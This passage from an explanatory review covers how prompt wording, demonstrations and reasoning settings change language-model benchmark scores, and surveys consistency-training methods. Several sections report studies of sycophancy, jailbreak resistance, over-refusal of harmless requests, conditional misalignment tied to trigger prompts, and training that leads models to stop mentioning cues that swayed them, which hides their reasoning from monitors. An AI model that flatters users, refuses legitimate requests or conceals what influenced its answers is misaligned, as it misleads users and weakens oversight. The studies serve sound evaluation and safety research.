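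Two models are more likely to swap ranks when prompts call for different methods. Manik and Wang compared two Gemma 4 models on a weighted average of four benchmarks. With no demonstrations and no request to reason, the larger model scored 77.6% and the smaller 75.1%. With worked demonstrations, the larger scored 69.9% and the smaller 75.8%. A ranking from only one of these prompts would not show that the demonstrations helped the smaller model and harmed the larger one.

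### More examples, smaller gaps

Prompt choice may matter less when the prompt contains many demonstrations. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) tested four models on nine artificial tasks, such as checking whether a binary string has an even number of zeros or whether a list of moves leads out of a maze. It used several prompting styles and up to 100 demonstrations, and collected 1.89 million predictions per model.

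Accuracy generally rose as de Wynter added demonstrations, and the gaps between models and between prompting styles narrowed. Average accuracy was usually highest with 50 to 100 demonstrations. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started very low but came close to that of ordinary prompts once there were enough intact demonstrations.

In the Bayesian account, an instruction contributes a fixed amount of evidence about the task, while every new demonstration adds more, so the instruction eventually has little influence. Some of the narrowing probably comes from answer format instead. The study counted answers in the wrong format as errors, and prompts with two demonstrations and no instructions often led to such answers. Further demonstrations would have made the required format clearer.

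Although the gaps between prompts shrank, accuracy still fell as the test inputs became less like the demonstrations, and it fell fastest with chain-of-thought prompts. Results also varied widely between tasks in the same formal class. Finding a fixed pattern in a string and checking a path through a maze both need only a fixed amount of memory, but the best average accuracy was 94% on the pattern task and 63% on the maze task. De Wynter tested models from 2024 or earlier and left out reasoning models, so current systems may do better.

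### Right once and right every time

A model can score very high on single tries and still fail often across a set of related questions. Kelly and colleagues therefore gave Humanity's First Exam a consistency score, which requires a model to be right on all 16 tries at a group of four versions, four tries per version. They estimated the chance of getting all 16 right from six runs of each version.

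This measure is strict. If a model answers one version correctly in five of six runs, the chance that four randomly chosen runs are all correct is only 5/15, or one third. If it answers the other three versions correctly every time, its average accuracy for the group is 96%, but its consistency score is 33%.

| Model | Correct on a single try | At least one of 16 tries correct | All 16 tries correct |
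|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

The five best models were correct on 96–98% of single tries but averaged 86% for consistency, partly because more tries give a model more chances to make a mistake. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each try would get through 16 tries without a mistake only 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their errors were concentrated in a few versions. GPT-6.2 Astra was correct on 97.8% of single tries and on 97.5% of sets of four tries at the same question, so it mostly failed the same questions each time.

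The changed details evidently affected the results. Depending on the model, in 61% to 85% of the groups where one of the top 12 models had any failure, it failed only one version and answered the other three correctly in every run. Different models also tended to fail the same version, as 15 of the 18 did in one group of spatial questions. A test with only one version of each question could therefore have made the models look either perfect or incapable on that group, depending on which version it used.

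A language model classified the wrong answers and attributed 73% of them to misreading an image, so most of these failures probably weren't strategy switches. But in 8%, the tested model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of using the changed detail, as we would expect from a recall strategy.

The test includes only questions that an earlier model had got wrong, so the 86% figure doesn't measure these models' reliability in everyday use. People who answered the original questions were right 90.8% of the time, and the best models did better than that on single tries. Nobody tested people on the altered versions or asked them the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

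Reducing the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low cut its consistency score from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. A score published without the reasoning setting could therefore be badly misleading for one type of task and nearly right for another.

### What to vary and what to report

A larger set of questions doesn't remove uncertainty about the prompt. In a simplified version of Messing's formula:

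> squared error of the score = (variance between questions) / (number of questions) + (variance between prompts) / (number of prompts)

Suppose results have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points between questions, and average scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between prompts. The table compares the error a tester would report from the questions alone with the error that also includes variation between prompts.

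| Questions | Prompts | Error from questions alone | Error including prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.3 points | 2.4 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.3 points | 1.5 points |

Using ten times as many questions makes the reported error tiny but improves the estimate less than adding four prompts does. Messing found the same problem in comparisons of chatbots. With one judge, one prompt and 2,000 comparisons, intervals that should have contained the correct value 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time. Messing recommends running a small pilot test to find out whether questions, prompts or judges cause the most variation, then spending the rest of the budget accordingly.

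Averaging scores over prompts is not enough if the prompts bring out different strategies. The two prompts in the puzzle example average 90% on familiar puzzles and 67.5% on altered ones, but neither prompt produces those scores on its own. Messing likewise advises testers to treat a switch from direct answers to written reasoning as a separate condition, not as another wording of the same prompt.

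Different changes to a test detect different problems:

| Change | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Run the same prompt again | Random variation |
| Reword the instruction or change the layout | Sensitivity to presentation |
| Reorder the options | Preference for a position |
| Change a detail so that the familiar answer is wrong | Reliance on recall |
| Add the instructions, documents or conversation expected in use | Effects of the wider context |
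| Have people score a sample of the answers | Mistakes by the scoring program |

Rewording questions isn't enough to detect reliance on recall, because a model that recalls the right answer will often be correct in every wording. Tests of values also need to vary the context, because conditional misalignment, which appears only in some contexts, may not show up in the usual test format.

A useful report would give the exact prompts, the number of demonstrations, the reasoning setting, and a separate score for each type of item. It would also include the range of scores across prompts, the share of questions answered correctly in every version, and the number of replies that the scoring program couldn't parse. If a test requires direct answers, Ariel and colleagues recommend stating how the tester obtained them and how many of the answers were long.

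### Claims that a score can support

A well-run test supports a claim about questions, prompts and settings like the ones it sampled. Extending that claim to a whole type of task requires evidence that the test covers the variety within that type. De Wynter's pattern and maze tasks share a formal description, but their scores differ by 31 points, which shows that a shared description isn't enough evidence.

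Comparisons between models can be valid even when the exact scores aren't stable. If one model leads by a wide margin across several reasonable prompts, it is probably better for that kind of use. A lead of one or two points with a single prompt is weak evidence, particularly if the models respond differently to demonstrations or reasoning.

A model that repeatedly solves items it couldn't have guessed or recalled has a strategy that works under that prompt. Failure is weaker evidence, because the model may have a suitable strategy that the prompt didn't bring out. Failure across many varied prompts makes inability more likely.

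A tester who doesn't know how often a model uses each strategy can sometimes still give a range for its score. If the invented puzzle model has only the two strategies, and each strategy's accuracy stays the same whichever altered puzzles the model uses it for, the model's score on altered puzzles must lie between 50% and 85%, below its 93% on familiar puzzles.

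## Can a model be made consistent without losing its ability to adapt?

A model that ignored its context would never switch strategy, but it couldn't follow a new instruction either. The sensitivity to context that makes a model copy a nearby example also lets it use a label that someone has just invented. A method for making models consistent therefore has to remove only some of this sensitivity.

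### Which changes should a model ignore?

In the film-review task, rewording "Label each review" as "Give each review a label" shouldn't change the answers, but adding "Here, *negative* means that the critic liked the film" should. A model that always answers "positive" is perfectly consistent when the prompt is reworded, but it doesn't follow the new definition. Tests therefore need to change the prompt's meaning to detect a loss of adaptability, as well as its wording to detect unwanted sensitivity.

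Even unwanted sensitivity is easy to mismeasure. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of facts such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked yes-or-no questions about who was in front of whom. They then asked again with some facts reversed ("Bob is behind Amy") and the list reordered. For each pair of answers:

> accuracy = share with both right + ½ × share with one right
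>
> consistency = share with both right + share with both wrong

A model can therefore become more consistent by giving the same wrong answer to both wordings of a question. When Jiang and Zhai switched off selected attention heads in Qwen3-8B, its consistency rose from 81% to 93%, but its accuracy fell from 64.5% to 59.0% on the original wording and from 59.5% to 52.0% on the new one, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

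### Training on many phrasings

Training a model on several phrasings of each instruction can make it less sensitive to wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) compared ways of doing this on four models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, using 48 datasets for training and 11 with different tasks for testing. Mixing the phrasings at random gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models, but answers to individual questions still depended heavily on the phrasing.

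Sadrieh attributes this to the phrasings interfering with one another during training. For 57% of the weights in Llama 3.2 1B, different phrasings of the same examples produced adjustments in opposite directions. Averaging the adjustments cancelled about a fifth of their overall size. Sadrieh's main remedy, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest 20% of each phrasing's adjustments. For each weight, it then finds the direction with the larger total and averages only the adjustments in that direction. If three phrasings produce adjustments of +3, +2 and −1 for a weight, the ordinary average is 1.3 and Prompt-TIES gives 2.5.

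On the two smallest models, this method roughly halved the variation in scores between phrasings of the same question, even on unfamiliar tasks. It reduced accuracy somewhat on Llama 3.2 1B but not on Qwen3 0.6B. It also needs memory to store a separate set of adjustments for each phrasing. The advantage disappeared on the two 8-billion-weight models, perhaps because Sadrieh trained only a small set of added weights in those models. Across all the training methods, the gap between the best and worst phrasings was still 34% to 57% of average performance.

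Prompt-TIES makes answers more stable, but not necessarily right. The trained Llama model was tested on six questions chosen because their answers had varied most. It gave the same answer under every phrasing for four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong. On unfamiliar tasks, the models could still follow new instructions. But Sadrieh didn't test instructions that contradict a familiar meaning, so the effect of Prompt-TIES on that kind of adaptation is unknown.

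Adding a direct penalty for inconsistency worked less well. In Sadrieh's experiments, penalizing differences between the output probabilities for different phrasings made Llama models more consistent on familiar tasks and phrasings, but not on new ones. Jiang and Zhai also found little transfer. After fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B answered every question correctly when the relation words had appeared in training. On "in front of" and "behind", which the training had left out, fine-tuning with a similar penalty raised its consistency only from 57.3% to 58.3%.

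### Training a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training usually targets a specific kind of misleading cue, such as a user who says they prefer a wrong answer. In the version that Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model first answers a question without the cue, then is trained to give the same answer when the cue is present. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares this output-based method with one that trains the model's internal states to match with and without the cue.

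Both methods reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, about equally well. They differed more on jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request so that a model will answer it. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Training | Disguised harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Matching outputs | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Matching internal states | 38.1% | 88.3% |

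The harmless requests were chosen to look harmful, so the table overstates how often the model would refuse in ordinary use. Unnecessary refusals are still a real problem, because the model has to distinguish disguised harmful requests from legitimate ones that resemble them. Irpan and colleagues expect adding suitable harmless examples to the training to reduce these refusals. They also warn that models might learn to ignore too much, and say their tests for this weren't exhaustive.

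Matching the outputs doesn't make the model process the two prompts the same way. In Gemma 3 4B, output-based training made the answers more alike, while the internal states for the two prompts moved further apart.

Consistency training can teach a model to hide a cue's influence. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, trained two open models to resist one cue, an argument for a wrong answer, then tested them on it and five others. After output-based training, the models were less likely to mention a cue when it had changed their answer, which makes their reasoning less useful to anyone monitoring it.

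Imran and colleagues' alternative, rate matching, doesn't specify what the response should say. It measures how often the model chooses the suggested answer with and without the cue, and rewards responses that bring the two rates together:

> reward = −(rate with cue − rate without cue) × (*T* − rate with cue)

*T* is 1 if the response gives the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. If the rates are 40% and 5%, a response that gives the suggested answer gets −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and any other response gets +0.14. Mentioning the cue doesn't affect the reward.

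Rate matching reduced the average influence of the five untrained cues on both models. Output-based training did so on Llama 3.1 8B but not on GPT OSS 20B, which it made more susceptible to one of the cues. Rate matching also largely preserved the models' tendency to mention the cues, although GPT OSS mentioned the trained one less. Rate matching needed 64 training questions, compared with at least 2,000 for output-based training, but it sampled 128 responses to each of two versions of every question, or 16,384 in total. All the cues pointed to wrong answers, so these tests don't show whether the models could still use a helpful hint.

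### When resistance spreads too far

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, came closer to showing a loss of adaptability. They trained Gemma 3 27B to give its ordinary answers to 200 prompts that contained facts about Hitler, and included 200 general examples in the training data. They then tested it with facts about 44 characters, some of them harmless. After output-based training, the model no longer took on any character's identity, however many facts the prompt contained.

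Gautam and colleagues count this as a successful defence. But the model had also learned from one bad example to ignore hints about harmless characters, and some users might want it to adapt to those. The prompts only implied a role, so we don't know whether the model would still accept an explicit request to play one.

The gains sometimes carried over to other problems. For example, output-based training against jailbreaks also reduced sycophancy. In models with conditional misalignment, the method nearly eliminated harmful answers to the trigger prompt and also worked on paraphrases of it. But methods that matched internal states worsened models' tendency to write distressed replies after a user repeatedly rejects their work.

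Consistency training also copies whatever the model does without the cue, good or bad, so it can entrench misalignment (*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, 2026). Irpan and colleagues avoided this problem by using only prompts that the model already handled safely.

### Rewarding agreement between answers

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own responses, can reward consistency directly. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) gives a higher reward when a model's answers to paraphrases of a question are more alike. An accuracy reward can be added. Without it, a model could in principle earn a high reward by repeating the same wrong or empty answer. To discourage generic replies, *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) also rewards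 informative answers and penalizes moving too far from the original model.

Jiang and Zhai rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for correct answers and added a smaller bonus when its answers to two wordings of a question agreed. In the better of two training runs, consistency on twelve relations left out of training rose from 60.0% to 83.5%, and accuracy on the original wording rose from 61.4% to 87.6%. The gain transferred to new words much better than the gain from fine-tuning had, but for "in front of" and "behind" it didn't extend to long lists. With 256 or more names, the answers to the two wordings agreed less often than expected by chance. Because the reward included correctness, the improvement isn't evidence that rewarding agreement helped.

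None of this teaches a model to change its answer when the meaning changes. Training on rules defined in the prompt does, but small models learned only a narrow skill from it, as described earlier.

### Using forgetting to balance memory and context

*Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) tried to preserve two strategies instead of suppressing one. It used small networks that had to classify words as nouns or adjectives. A network could memorise the answer for each word or infer it from the word's position in the sentence. The memorised information is largely in the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the network processes any context.

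With ordinary training, the networks soon lost the ability to use position for words with random embeddings, which they couldn't have memorized. Erasing all the embeddings every 1,000 steps preserved this ability, but the networks stopped relying on memory even for common words. Anand and colleagues therefore erased the embeddings only early in training. The networks then used memory for common words and position for rare or new ones, and a longer period of erasing made them rely more on position.

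This is better evidence about strategy than most consistency studies provide. The researchers put nouns where adjectives belonged and vice versa, so a model relying on memory would give a different answer from one relying on position.

However, the networks relied on memory for common words and on context for rare ones, regardless of whether the context was relevant. Such a network would tend to rely on memory when a prompt gives new meanings to common words like "positive" and "negative". The method could therefore help a model learn new words without helping it follow swapped labels.

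Anand and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 on ordinary text while temporarily replacing about 10% of the tokens' embeddings with random ones. The model became much better at logical arguments that contained unfamiliar tokens, and did about as well as before on arguments without them. This is some evidence of transfer, but the researchers left testing the method in large-scale training to future work.

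### Telling a model how to reason

Changing the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't permanently reduce the model's ability to adapt. A user can shorten an agent's history, as described earlier, or name the method the model should use. *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues, 2025) tested the second approach on puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. Each prompt defined a method and listed its steps, and the researchers checked 100 responses per prompt by hand. The table gives the results for Phi-4, a 14-billion-weight model from Microsoft.

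| Method | Used when requested | Used without a request | Accuracy when requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume something and follow the consequences | 99% | 88% | 45.1% |
| Build a chain of deductions | 61% | 12% | 49.0% |
| Combine several relations step by step | 81% | 12% | 47.1% |
| Merge statements into one conclusion | 55% | 17% | 47.4% |

Accuracy was 47.2% when no method was requested. The instruction therefore changed how the model reasoned but hardly changed its accuracy. The same was true of a small reasoning model, which followed the requested method in 32% to 81% of responses. Requesting a method also made little difference to accuracy on a second set of puzzles.

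Zhang and colleagues calculate that Phi-4 would have scored 82.9% if it had always used a method that led to the right answer. They conclude that the model is poor at choosing methods. But giving a model four attempts raises its chance of being right at least once, even if all four use the same method. Four independent attempts, each with a 47% chance of success, would include a correct answer 92% of the time. Real attempts at the same puzzle aren't independent, so the comparison is rough, but much of the apparent benefit of choosing better methods could come from having more attempts.

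Other studies also find that such prompts barely improve reasoning models' accuracy. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that these models perform about equally well with several kinds of prompt, including a request for step-by-step reasoning. Ariel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Meincke and colleagues that found negligible gains from such requests. But stable accuracy doesn't mean the method is fixed. The reasoning model in Zhang and colleagues' study often changed method when told to.

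### Stating the strategy first

A prompt can also have a model work out a strategy from examples before using it. In Tan, Wang and colleagues' *StrategyBench* (2026), Qwen3-8B read three examples of a task and wrote a general strategy, which Qwen3-4B then applied to new questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the six task types.

| Type of task | Examples only | Written strategy | Step-by-step reasoning | Strategy and reasoning |
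|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 34.3 | 15.9 | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| Logic | 11.2 | 38.6 | 43.1 | 55.3 |
| Language | 4.4 | 22.1 | 19.4 | 36.1 |
| Procedural | 0.8 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 26.0 |

A written strategy alone more than halved accuracy on numerical tasks, presumably because a model given the rule still has to do the calculation. Combining the strategy with step-by-step reasoning gave the best accuracy on every type of task. Some of the gain may have come from the larger model that wrote the strategy, which had twice as many weights as the model that applied it.

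Tan and colleagues also measured stability: they shuffled the examples, had the strategy rewritten each time, and recorded how often the most common of three answers appeared. With a written strategy alone, stability on procedural tasks was 66.9%, higher than with examples alone, but only 1% of the answers were correct. On logic tasks, adding a strategy to step-by-step reasoning raised stability from 69.7% to 80.2% and improved accuracy.

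Writing the strategy down keeps the instructions the same from one question to the next, but the second model can still misapply them. The approach is adaptable in that new examples produce a new strategy. However, each test involved a single task, so nobody has shown whether a model would abandon its written strategy when the task changed.

### A stable answer can hide an unstable strategy

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for changes that answers alone don't reveal. They measured interactions, the effects that words have together beyond their separate effects. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green hand" means a beginner. The interaction between the two words is:

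> interaction = score with both words − score with "green" only − score with "hand" only + score with neither

The score measures how strongly the model favours the correct answer when the other words are hidden. Interactions among larger groups of words use a longer formula.

Qin and colleagues then made trivial changes to prompts, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". In their examples where the model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important interactions still reversed direction, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

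Interactions are calculated from the model's scores on questions with some words hidden. If the interactions change between two prompts, the prompts must produce different scores on at least some of those questions, so the model isn't using exactly the same strategy for both. But questions with missing words are unnatural, and these differences may rarely matter in practice. Interactions were more stable in larger models and when prompts included demonstrations, but the improvement was mainly among small groups of words, whose interactions were already the most stable.
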